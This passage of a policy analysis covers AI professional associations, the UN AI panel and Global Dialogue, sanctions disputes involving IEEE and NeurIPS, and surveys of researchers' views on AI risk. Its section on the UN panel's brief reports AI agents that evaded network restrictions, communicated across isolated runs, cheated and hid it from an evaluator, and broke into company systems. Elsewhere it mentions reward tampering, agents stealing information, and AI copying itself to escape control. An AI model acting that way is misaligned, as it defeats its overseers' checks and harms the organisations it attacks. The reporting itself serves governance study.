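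In February 2026, IASEAI took part in events around the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to Globethics, it co-hosted a day of meetings with AI Safety Connect, a group that brings together officials, companies and researchers. On 20 February, Russell represented IASEAI at a session on how governments could coordinate on AI safety. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises the session.

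IASEAI and UNESCO co-hosted the second IASEAI conference on 24–26 February at UNESCO House in Paris. It drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. If that figure is comparable to AAAI's, attendance grew only modestly in a year.

Much of the programme concerned governance. BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, sent a representative to a full-day workshop called "Who Watches the Watchers?" (announced in Werner (2026), *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26*). Researchers presented indexes of human rights and democratic values in AI policy (Rutgers AI Ethics Lab, *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*). Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* reports that the conference emphasised an urgent need for international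 red lines.

The OECD and UNESCO gave IASEAI two prestigious venues and access to their officials, but this did not amount to endorsing its recommendations. The formal status IASEAI was seeking in January 2026 would give it more lasting access. It wanted accreditation, a form of observer status, at the UN and UNESCO. It also wanted to become a liaison organisation at ISO, which would let it comment on draft standards and join technical discussions, but not vote. The ISO route may be more useful, because the European bodies writing standards for the AI Act draw heavily on ISO's work.

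IASEAI is not known to have answered a government consultation in 2026. ACM's US committee answers several a year on AI, but it has a settled procedure for approving drafts. IASEAI is also not known to have issued a statement on the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems. If it did stay silent, it missed an opportunity, since breaking into other computers is one of Russell's own examples of a red line.

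### Russell's views and the association's

Russell speaks to journalists far more often than IASEAI publishes recommendations, and his views go further than the association's. ČT24's *Rizika AI vůči lidstvu jsou jasná, ale rozhoduje tlak investorů* carried an interview in New Delhi in which he told AFP that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette" with everyone on Earth, which he considered a complete failure of their duty. In the Indian Express interview *‘AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct’*, Amitabh Sinha asked him about his call for a moratorium on AI development. Russell replied that it could be very short but should last until developers had made AI "really, really safe".

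He has been unusually specific about what level of AI risk is acceptable. Stellar Moments reports that he thought people might tolerate an AI system that impersonated a human once a month. For human extinction, he suggested a limit of perhaps one chance in 100 million a year, or about one in a million over a century.

Nobody could confirm such a low figure by testing. Even if testers were looking for a less drastic failure that they could safely observe, they would need to run a million copies of the system for 300 years without seeing it to be 95 per cent confident that it happened less than once in 100 million years of operation. Developers would instead have to prove from the system's design that it is safe, and Russell acknowledges that they do not understand their models well enough to do that. A government that enforced his limit would therefore have to keep today's most capable models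 off the market, which in practice would amount to the moratorium.

AI companies object that nobody knows how to comply with such a requirement. Russell answers that regulators would not accept this excuse from the builder of a nuclear power station. The comparison is fair as an argument about who should bear the burden of proof. But engineers can calculate the risk of a reactor failure, and nobody can yet do the same for a language model, so a regulator would have no reliable number to compare with the limit.

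Russell also thinks governments should control AI through computer chips. A chip would check a mathematical proof that a program was safe before running it, and people could not remove the check by copying or altering the software. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, he said that a "kill switch" for AI agents would need a cryptographic shutdown code that a misbehaving model could not crack or disable. He worries that agents told to make a profit might steal inside information and trade on it. So far, he said, agents that stole information had been as naive as children robbing a bank, but they would eventually learn to hide their tracks. Like his risk limit, the chip check would require a proof that developers cannot yet produce.

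The association's five policy priorities include none of these proposals, although the red lines come close. They also leave out legal liability, which Russell discussed at length in the webinar. He thinks that if companies had to pay for the harm they caused, they would need insurance, and insurers would insist on safety procedures. An official who hears Russell describe any of these ideas should ask whether the Council has voted on it. This matters more at IASEAI than at AAAI because the public knows IASEAI mainly through its president.

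### Whom IASEAI speaks for

IASEAI can state its demands more plainly than a general AI society. In 2023, nineteen AAAI presidents asked governments to "insightfully regulate applications", a phrase that almost anyone could accept. IASEAI asked for binding standards less than three months after its incorporation, and a government can tell whether it has met that request.

Officials learn less about AI researchers' views when IASEAI supports binding standards than they would if AAAI's members voted for them, because people who join IASEAI generally want AI to be safe already. The invitation-only conference of 2025 made this problem worse, because the organisers chose from people who had already expressed an interest.

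The Center for AI Policy, which sent a representative, observed that the conference "primarily convened those already committed to AI safety". It thought such discussions had to include people who doubted the need for regulation, whether because of economic competition, national security or distrust of government. The center itself campaigned for AI safety laws in Washington and considered voluntary commitments insufficient.

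Russell argues that IASEAI is closer to the public than its opponents are. In the webinar he contrasted it with technology companies backed by trillions of dollars, and cited polls showing widespread concern about jobs, children and machines more intelligent than people. At UNESCO he told the audience that their job was to "inform and mobilise this public opinion". He can also cite his 2015 argument that a professional society that stays silent is still responsible for what predictably follows.

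That is a good reason for IASEAI to exist, but it does not answer the criticism. Polls show what the public fears, and governments can commission their own. Governments need technical judgement from an AI association, and an official may reasonably wonder whether an association trying to mobilise voters would report evidence that weakened its case. Other experts have combined campaigning with technical advice. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War campaigned openly in the 1980s, and governments still took its members seriously on what a nuclear explosion would do to a city's hospitals. Other doctors could check what it said about burns and radiation, so it did not need to represent every doctor.

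IASEAI has less settled science to draw on, so it would gain more from showing where its experts disagree. The Council includes an IBM executive, a critic of the pause letter and the head of a humanitarian network. If the Council published its votes and the dissenters' objections, a ministry could see which proposals had support from across the Council and which came mainly from the president.

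## The UN's AI bodies, Chinese associations and sanctions

By January 2026, when IASEAI was seeking accreditation at the UN, the General Assembly had created two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) consists of 40 experts who summarise research on AI for governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is an annual conference where governments and others discuss how to manage AI. Neither reserves a place for professional associations, so associations such as ACM and IASEAI have to compete for attention with companies, charities and universities.

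### How the UN chose its scientific panel

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, sets the rules for both bodies. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The panel reviews existing research and must publish one summary report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments how often a safeguard fails but should not tell them to require a better one. The resolution also limits both bodies to civilian AI, which excludes autonomous weapons.

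The resolution set out how to choose the members:

1. The Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria.
2. Candidates disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality. Those who join the panel must keep these disclosures up to date.
3. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people on the basis of their expertise, with a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes. He gives "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.
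4. The General Assembly appoints the members for three years.

More than 2,600 people were candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, so about one in 65 was appointed. The appointees serve from February 2026 to February 2029. Governments had agreed to the resolution without a vote, but they approved the appointments in a recorded vote of 117 to two. The other 74 of the UN's 193 member states abstained or did not vote.

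The panel can have no more than two members of any nationality, so it must include people from at least 20 countries. This limit applies even to the United States and China, where nearly all developers of the most advanced AI are based. The UN therefore gave up some expertise to get a panel that more governments might trust. The contributors to AAAI's 2025 report were a narrower group, and none of the 40 had a Chinese affiliation.

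### Why the experts do not represent associations

Members of the panel serve in a personal capacity, so a member who also sat on ACM's council would not represent ACM on the panel.

The resolution gives no reason for this rule, but a panel of association delegates would be hard to run. If 40 associations each sent a delegate, many would want to approve the text before their names went on it. ACM's US committee needs the agreement of its Executive Committee and of ACM's management for a single consultation response. A report that had to pass 40 such procedures would probably miss its annual deadline, and it would keep only the passages that no association objected to. The UN would also have had to decide which associations deserved a seat. Leaving out either the American or the Chinese societies would have caused an argument before the panel met.

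The resolution does not require governments to approve the AI panel's text. By contrast, government delegates approve the main summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, which gives those summaries political weight but also lets governments argue over the wording. The AI panel's members control what they write, but governments can more easily ignore it.

The drawback of having the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity is that AI researchers did not elect them and no professional society has promised to act on their findings. If the panel reported that publishing a certain kind of research was dangerous, someone would still have to persuade NeurIPS, AAAI and the other conferences to change their rules.

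Associations can still help the panel in modest ways. The panel may consult outside experts informally, and a society could suggest names or point it to research. A society can also encourage its members to answer the next open call. But the resolution gives no special weight to a learned society's nominations.

The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The rules require one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio attended IASEAI's first conference, and Ressa was a listed speaker. Associations bring such people together and help them become known, which may be a more realistic way to influence the panel than a formal nomination.

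### The first report

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Global Dialogue opened. According to IISD, a research institute that covers UN meetings, the report's main warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, drew three warnings from the report when he opened the Dialogue, according to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session. He warned first about speed, saying that AI reached a billion people in two years, whereas the internet took 15, and that AI systems now write code and act online with less and less human oversight. His second warning was that a handful of companies and countries hold most of the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems. The third was that a lie produced with AI can now persuade people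 as effectively as the truth, and that people can dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

Bengio went further on loss of control in an interview with Kawamori (*Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*). He said there was growing evidence that AI systems behave deceptively, and that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable ones will not cause catastrophic harm, either on their own or through misuse.

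This claim is carefully limited. It gives no probability, and scientists cannot guarantee the safety of most technologies. It is a good reason to fund research and testing, but a government would need more to decide how strict its rules should be.

The associations' own publications had already covered most of this. Respondents to AAAI's 2025 survey most often chose misinformation when asked for the most pressing ethical challenges, and ACM warned in 2023 about catastrophic harm from generative AI. The panel's main advantage is a guaranteed audience. It presents its report to governments at the Global Dialogue each year, and its co-chairs can meet the whole General Assembly up to twice a year to hear members' views. AAAI has no such meetings and depends on officials finding its report and choosing to read it.

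### The brief on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The next publication from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (21 September 2026), examined how AI agents behaved during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests between May and July. The agents got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's computer systems, all without a person directing the individual steps.

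The panel used both companies' disclosures, wider research and an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It explained how training can produce "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, and "reward tampering", in which the system interferes with the scoring. It found that when a system's goals conflict with people's, greater capability can help it find loopholes and conceal its actions.

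The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when one might happen. It rightly noted that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones. One incident also cannot show how common such behaviour is, and the companies involved supplied much of the evidence.

ACM or AAAI could have written a similar brief. ACM already has a suitable format in its TechBriefs, and the panel's experts, like an association, had no legal power to make a company hand over evidence. The panel reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity deal with failures, but it offered these as options and made no recommendations. An association could have been more useful here, because it isn't bound by the UN's rule against prescriptive advice and could recommend one of the options.

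It could also help to collect reports of incidents. The panel noted that no single organisation or country sees enough of them to recognise every pattern. In US aviation, pilots and others can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and analysts look for common causes. An association whose members work for competing AI companies could try something similar. Companies' confidentiality agreements would be a serious obstacle, so governments would probably have to protect anyone who reports incidents.

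### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue, which took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. The resolution opens the Dialogue to governments and "all relevant stakeholders", and López mentioned civil society, academia and the technical community among those who had contributed. A professional association could fit any of these descriptions.

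Tammsaar welcomed nearly 4,000 participants. The organisers had also received written contributions, but the automatic transcript garbles their number ("over 50 1,600").

With so many people present, an association could hardly rely on speaking. If the two days had offered 12 hours of speaking time, an equal share would have been less than 11 seconds per participant. Governments had their own high-level segment, so the other participants had less. A written contribution gives an association room to make an argument, although officials with a lot to read may not get to it.

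The resolution lists seven broad subjects for the Dialogue, including safe AI systems, human oversight, human rights and how different countries' rules can work together. Associations have expertise in most of them. In his speech, Guterres asked for common minimum requirements for the most advanced systems and common methods for evaluating their risks. IEEE's committees write technical methods of this kind, and IEEE could offer to help without asking governments to accept a new regulator.

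Guterres also used the occasion to make demands that the panel could not make under its mandate. He proposed a pledge under which companies would test AI systems for safety before children could use them, and he called for a ban on autonomous weapons even though the Dialogue was about civilian AI. It is reasonable for the panel to report what the evidence supports and for a political leader to argue for what governments should do about it, as long as the audience can tell the two apart. But an official who heard the demands right after a summary of the panel's report might assume that the 40 experts had endorsed them.

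The Dialogue produces a summary written by its co-chairs, not binding decisions. Tammsaar described its aim as understanding differences between governments and finding areas of agreement. Associations will have a better opportunity to contribute in 2027, when the second Dialogue meets in New York. Its co-chairs must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, taking account of earlier summaries and contributions from others. At that stage, two or three sentences that a diplomat could insert into a draft would be more useful than another list of principles.

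Neither UN body is certain to last. The General Assembly may reconsider both during a review in its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027, before the first panel members' terms end. The resolution also directs the UN to support them from existing resources and encourages governments, companies and foundations to make publicly disclosed donations.

### The American objection

The US government opposes giving the UN a larger role. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or "constrain it with new global governance structure". He said the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

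The panel and the Dialogue do not constrain anyone, so his objection applies mainly to what other governments want to build next. At the same meeting, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, called for a single set of global standards for safe AI development, and his French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the need for regulation with the early atomic age. A practical reason for caution about such plans is that an institution needing every government's consent can take years to decide anything, as the UN talks on autonomous weapons have shown. But national rules also have gaps. The panel noted in its brief that AI failures can cross borders, and a government cannot inspect a foreign developer without that country's cooperation.

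Borenstein and Peltz name three company heads who addressed the council: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Borenstein and Peltz mention no speaker from a professional association. Amodei and Altman warned that AI could endanger humanity and asked governments to set safeguards. Their warnings carry weight because their companies make the products in question. Diplomats would still have had good reason to hear from someone with similar knowledge and no product to sell.

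AAAI, ACM and IEEE are American corporations. If any of them supported a UN regulator, it would be asking for something the US government had just rejected. Chinese associations are in the opposite position, because their government wants the UN to play a larger part.

### The Chinese associations' initiative

On 13 April 2026, 16 Chinese scientific societies issued a joint text on AI governance. All the drafting bodies are Chinese, although the English title, *Initiative of the Global Science and Technology Society on AI Governance* (2026), suggests that one worldwide society wrote it. The Chinese title means roughly "initiative by science and technology associations on global AI governance".

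The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence is listed first among the drafters of an initiative on global AI governance. The others include societies for automation, electronics and computer science, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national umbrella body for scientific societies, organised the work, according to the note that introduces the Chinese text. Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* instead names a policy research association as the organiser.

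The initiative has five parts:

- **Benefit.** AI research should serve human well-being, and researchers should share examples of AI that have helped the public.
- **Security.** AI must always remain under human control, and ethics review should cover the whole life of a research project.
- **Fairness.** All countries should take part equally in AI research and governance. The societies oppose "technological hegemony, academic barriers, exclusive 'small circles'" and unreasonable monopolies.
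- **Cooperation.** Countries should recognise one another's standards and work towards an international institution within the UN to govern AI.
- **Communication.** Associations should explain AI's state of development and its risks to the public, and tighten ethical checks on academic publishing.

The part on security is unusually direct about loss of control. The societies list algorithmic abuse, disinformation, leaks of private data and manipulation of models as immediate risks. They list AI systems escaping control, copying themselves and acting to escape on their own as potential systemic risks. The 2023 public letter from nineteen AAAI presidents mentions none of these systemic risks.

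The initiative is much vaguer about what to do. The societies promise to explore systems for monitoring, early warning and joint prevention, but they don't say who would build them or by when. They also don't explain what stronger checks on publishing would involve. These could resemble the ethics review at NeurIPS or give officials more say over what researchers publish.

The text reached people beyond the 16 societies when a Chinese association for teachers who run science activities for young people republished it and asked its members to put the ideas into practice. ACM has similarly tried to interest teachers in its Code, and CAST's network gives such work a very wide reach. It is unknown whether the teachers changed their lessons.

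### Are the associations professional, neutral and cross-border?

According to Digital Watch, the release announcing the initiative credited scientific associations with a "professional, neutral, and cross-border role". The word "neutral" does not appear in the initiative itself.

The claim to be professional is fair, since these are scientific societies and researchers who commented on the release raised specific technical problems. Cui Yong of Tsinghua University, for example, warned about unclear responsibility for AI agents' decisions, criminals' use of agents in telephone fraud, and cross-border data leaks when agents connect to one another. The claim to be cross-border is an aspiration, since no foreign society helped draft the text.

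Neutrality is the weakest of the three claims. The societies open by praising China's approach to AI governance, which they say has consistently given equal weight to development and security. The government's own Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which China (2025) submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, also gives the two equal weight. The societies repeat its phrase about building "a community with a shared future" for humanity, and their call for a UN institution is in line with Beijing's policy.

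Any scientific society can agree with its government and still be right. ACM's proposal to rank AI systems by risk, for example, resembles an earlier one from the European Commission. Officials may also accept more of a society's technical advice if they recognise its language. If loss of control appears in a text that CAST organised, a foreign diplomat can reasonably infer that the subject is acceptable in official Chinese discussions, which is useful to know before a negotiation.

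But the societies also ask everyone to respect the AI policies that each country adopts in light of its own conditions. A technical body that follows this advice will find it hard to tell any government, including its own, that a policy is unsafe. The 16 societies' neutrality would be easier to believe if they published a finding that embarrassed a Chinese developer or ministry. An incident like the one at OpenAI would be a good test if it happened at a Chinese laboratory, because the societies would have to choose between a public technical inquiry and silence.

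Liang Zheng, who directs a centre on AI governance at Tsinghua University, told Xinhua that scientific groups have a responsibility to build consensus, define boundaries and offer solutions. US associations have made similar claims about themselves, but US sanctions limit whom these associations can legally work with.

### IEEE and Huawei in 2019

On 16 May 2019 the US Department of Commerce added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List. Sending certain US goods, software or technical information to an organisation on this list requires a licence. IEEE (2019) explained that an email or a conversation can count as an export, and that violations can lead to large fines or prison.

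The rules exempt information open to the public, such as a talk at a conference anyone may attend. Peer review is harder to classify because a reviewer reads a manuscript before publication. IEEE took a cautious view and issued guidance on 22 May, and editors received an email telling them not to use Huawei employees as reviewers. A screenshot of the email spread on Chinese social media, according to Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts*, and IEEE confirmed the restriction on 29 May.

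The China Computer Federation, China's main society for computer scientists, responded the next day by suspending its cooperation with IEEE's publications division (IANS, *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*). Researchers around the world also criticised IEEE.

IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June, 11 days after its first guidance and four days after confirming the policy in public. In *A message from the IEEE President*, Moura (2019) told members that IEEE had acted promptly to protect volunteers from legal penalties and had asked the US government how far the rules applied. After the government answered, IEEE allowed employees of Huawei and its affiliates to serve as editors and reviewers again. They could also remain members, submit papers, speak at open conferences and vote on internal governance.

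Huawei employees still could not join a technical discussion by email unless the list was open or had a public archive. IEEE also warned members that sending technical information to a Huawei employee, even at an IEEE address, might fall under the export rules, and advised them to consult their own lawyers about private conversations.

Moura called IEEE "non-political", but added that an organisation registered in New York has to obey US law. Both statements can be true if IEEE is neutral only within the limits of that law. IEEE did not choose to punish Huawei, and it sought an interpretation that let it treat the company's staff more equally, but for 11 days it treated reviewers differently because of their employer. It would have done less damage by asking the government before telling editors to exclude anyone, although its volunteers might have run a legal risk while they waited.

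The episode is also a clear example of an association getting something useful from a government. IEEE asked officials a narrow legal question, got an answer and changed its rules within days. Its broader advice on AI ethics has had no known result comparable to this.

### NeurIPS and the sanctions link of 2026

NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, made a similar mistake seven years later. On 23 March 2026 it released a handbook that linked to the US Treasury's sanctions search tool, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* quotes the accompanying clause, which barred NeurIPS from accepting papers by anyone on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, or by people or institutions affiliated with someone on it.

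The SDN list freezes its targets' assets and bars Americans from doing business with them. But the search tool also covers other lists with much narrower effects. Huawei, for example, is on a Treasury list that restricts trading in its securities but does not cover research papers. An author who followed the link would have found Huawei's name and might well have concluded that its researchers could not submit. Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* reported that the policy effectively excluded Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

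Chinese associations reacted within two days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on computer scientists to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. It threatened to take the conference off its recommended list unless NeurIPS corrected the policy promptly. Universities can use such lists to judge researchers' publications. The next day the Chinese Association of Automation announced that it would unconditionally remove NeurIPS from its own list. HK01's *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊* reproduces the reasons it gave.

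On 27 March, CAST joined in. Its *Statement* (2026) ended applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the money to other conferences. It also barred researchers applying for CAST projects from listing papers from that year's conference among their representative achievements. As the one exception, CAST would still recognise a paper's influence if the relevant Chinese society had evaluated the work fairly.

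Later that day NeurIPS apologised. It explained that its foundation and its lawyers had misunderstood each other, and that the link covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow (NeurIPS, 2026). It corrected the link and said the resulting policy was consistent with those of ACM, IEEE and its own earlier conferences. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that NeurIPS had returned to its previous policy, which barred only organisations on the SDN list.

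| | IEEE, 2019 | NeurIPS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Huawei employees who reviewed or edited papers | Authors at a wide range of sanctioned organisations |
| Cause | A cautious reading of new export controls | A link to the wrong set of sanctions |
| Response of Chinese associations | One society suspended cooperation on publications | Calls for a boycott, removal from a recommended list, loss of CAST funding |
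| Time to reversal | 11 days from the first guidance | 4 days |
| Reason for reversal | Clarification from the US government | NeurIPS found that its policy was stricter than the law |

NeurIPS thanked researchers for pointing out the problem, so the complaints evidently helped. The boycott probably added urgency, because a conference depends on people to submit and review papers. But NeurIPS says it never meant to adopt the wider restrictions, and if so, it would have had little reason to defend them even without a boycott.

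The corrected policy still excludes entities under SDN sanctions. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, counts 873 of these in China, though few are likely to do machine learning research. A later version of the handbook has only one line on the subject, which refers authors to US State Department guidelines and doesn't mention the SDN list. NeurIPS could have given authors a fuller explanation, since one link had just caused an international dispute.

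### After the apology

CAST did not withdraw its measures after NeurIPS reversed its policy. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported on 19 April, more than three weeks after the reversal, that CAST still refused to count papers from NeurIPS 2026. According to the article, the dispute had underlined for China the need for a separate AI research system that does not depend on the United States.

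CAST had a legitimate complaint in March, when a conference that claims to welcome the whole world appeared to bar some of China's largest technology companies. CAST's continued refusal is harder to justify, because the sanction now falls mainly on Chinese researchers. They had no part in writing the handbook, but they lose travel money and credit for papers that the conference is willing to accept.

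The 16 societies issued their initiative, which objects to "academic barriers", two and a half weeks after NeurIPS apologised. Xinhua's report on the initiative ended with the NeurIPS boycott and did not mention the apology. A comparison of HK01's report with Jiang (2026), *New initiative advocates for global AI governance*, shows that at least one drafter of the initiative, the Chinese Association of Automation, had told researchers to boycott the conference. A society can consistently oppose barriers and boycott a conference that imposes one, but that argument is weaker once the conference has removed the barrier.

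American and Chinese associations face different kinds of pressure. US law limits whom IEEE and NeurIPS may deal with, but not what positions they take on AI risk. Both organisations went further than the law required, then publicly corrected themselves. Chinese societies can deal with foreigners more freely, but on AI governance they have so far kept close to their government's language.

Work on AI risk would be harder if research communities were separate. Researchers in one country would learn less about failures already found elsewhere, and a conference's ethics rules affect only the people who submit papers to it. Associations can't lift sanctions, but they can avoid adding to them by mistake. Before its next call for papers, a conference could have a sanctions lawyer check the exact wording and links, and ask a few researchers in the affected countries how they understand them.

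## Surveys and open letters as evidence of what researchers think

An association needs to know what AI researchers think before it can speak for them, but few associations have tried to find out. Most of the evidence comes from surveys by academics and independent groups, and from open letters that researchers have signed as individuals. Surveys can show how opinion is divided if the respondents are representative, while letters show only what their signatories agree on.

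### Whom researchers trusted in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked researchers how much they trusted scientific associations. In September and October 2019 they contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or at ICML, another leading machine learning conference, and 524 of them (17 per cent) completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent imagined that five organisations, chosen at random from a longer list, could strongly shape advanced AI, then rated how much they trusted each one to act in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

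Non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored highest, above 2, which stood for "a fair amount of trust". The European Union scored 1.98 and the UN 1.74. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored higher than Facebook and the Chinese technology companies. Governments scored low, and armed forces scored lower still. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, less than half the 1.56 it received from the American public in 2018.

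These scores are encouraging for associations, but they do not mean that researchers have authorized associations to speak for them. A researcher might trust a society to act decently and still object if it took a position on military AI on her behalf. Scientific associations also had little power over AI in 2019, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out, so they had had few chances to lose researchers' trust. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, which may have raised the scores of scientific bodies and lowered those of companies.

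The scores are dated because they predate ChatGPT, and no survey from 2025 or 2026 is known to have asked AI researchers the same question. The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 1,013 AI experts covered governance and, according to O'Donovan and colleagues, found that both experts and the public wanted more regulation, but that finding does not show whom the experts would trust to regulate.

The 2019 survey also helps show how widely researchers shared the views in the autonomous weapons letters, whose organisers could not count those who disagreed. In the survey, 58 per cent of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on such weapons, and 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation took up the work. The letter-writers were evidently close to majority opinion among conference authors, though a researcher can refuse to build a weapon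 without believing that a treaty against it would work.

### How far researchers disagree about severe risk

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at NeurIPS, AAAI, IJCAI or three other venues. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

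Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. A society that announced "researchers put the risk at one in ten" would hide this wide spread. The figures are also guesses about something that has never happened, and AI Impacts itself warns that experts may not be accurate on such questions.

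Respondents were split almost evenly over what pace of AI progress in the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 34 per cent choosing a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. A campaigner could truthfully report that 63 per cent wanted AI to go no faster, and a company lobbyist could report the same share for no slower, because both can count the respondents who chose the current pace.

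The wording of a question can also change the answers substantially. Respondents to AI Impacts gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked instead when people could automate every occupation, respondents gave a 50% chance by 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. In their own survey, in June and July 2024, they asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and received 3,718 answers. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, while 4 per cent named alignment and control and only 3 per cent named existential risk. They conclude that policymakers should concentrate on harms that already concern the public.

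The results conflict less than the argument suggests. A researcher may see a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fraud, as Portfolio also notes. Even in the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46 per cent for very powerful AI with badly set goals. Both groups of respondents put misinformation ahead of loss of control. The open question shows what respondents think of first, but governments also have to prepare for some dangers that few people would name first.

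Opinion also depends on where researchers work. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents researchers at those companies, because the companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws its sample.

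All these researchers gave their answers before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems. The news site Cybernews ran a more recent survey, of 103 researchers, on 1–9 October. Almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Even if those 103 people had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, so the result cannot show whether the incidents changed researchers' views.

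### How self-selection can shift a result

Most researchers do not answer these surveys. AI Impacts got usable answers from about 8 per cent of the addresses it contacted, and O'Donovan and colleagues from about 4 per cent. If people with a certain opinion are more likely to reply, the results will be biased towards that opinion.

Suppose a society emails 10,000 researchers, of whom 2,000 are seriously worried about a catastrophe, and the worried ones are more willing to answer.

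| | Worried | Not worried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Response rate | 20% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Answers | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Share of answers | 40% | 60% | 100% |

The society would report that 40 per cent of researchers are worried, twice the true figure. The usual margin of error for 1,000 answers is about three percentage points, which would make the result look precise. Emailing 100,000 people would not help, because the same response rates would again produce 40 per cent.

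In the AI Impacts survey, 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similar outcome. The true share would be about 34 per cent if such people were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, and about 68 per cent if they were half as likely.

Before a public event on AI and existential risk at Harvard University, the audience gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent on a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which researchers had given 5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to come. The slightly different wording and the more than two years between the surveys may also have contributed.

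AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes a good case that nothing so drastic happened in its 2023 survey. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and AI Impacts paid participants. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, which means few quit when extinction came up. Most persuasively, the median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety campaigners cannot have produced that figure.

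This defence covers 2023, when 15 per cent of those contacted took part. In the next round the response rate fell to 10 per cent and the median doubled, so the same check is more important there. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that self-selection may also work the other way, with surveys attracting too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

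### Letters without associations

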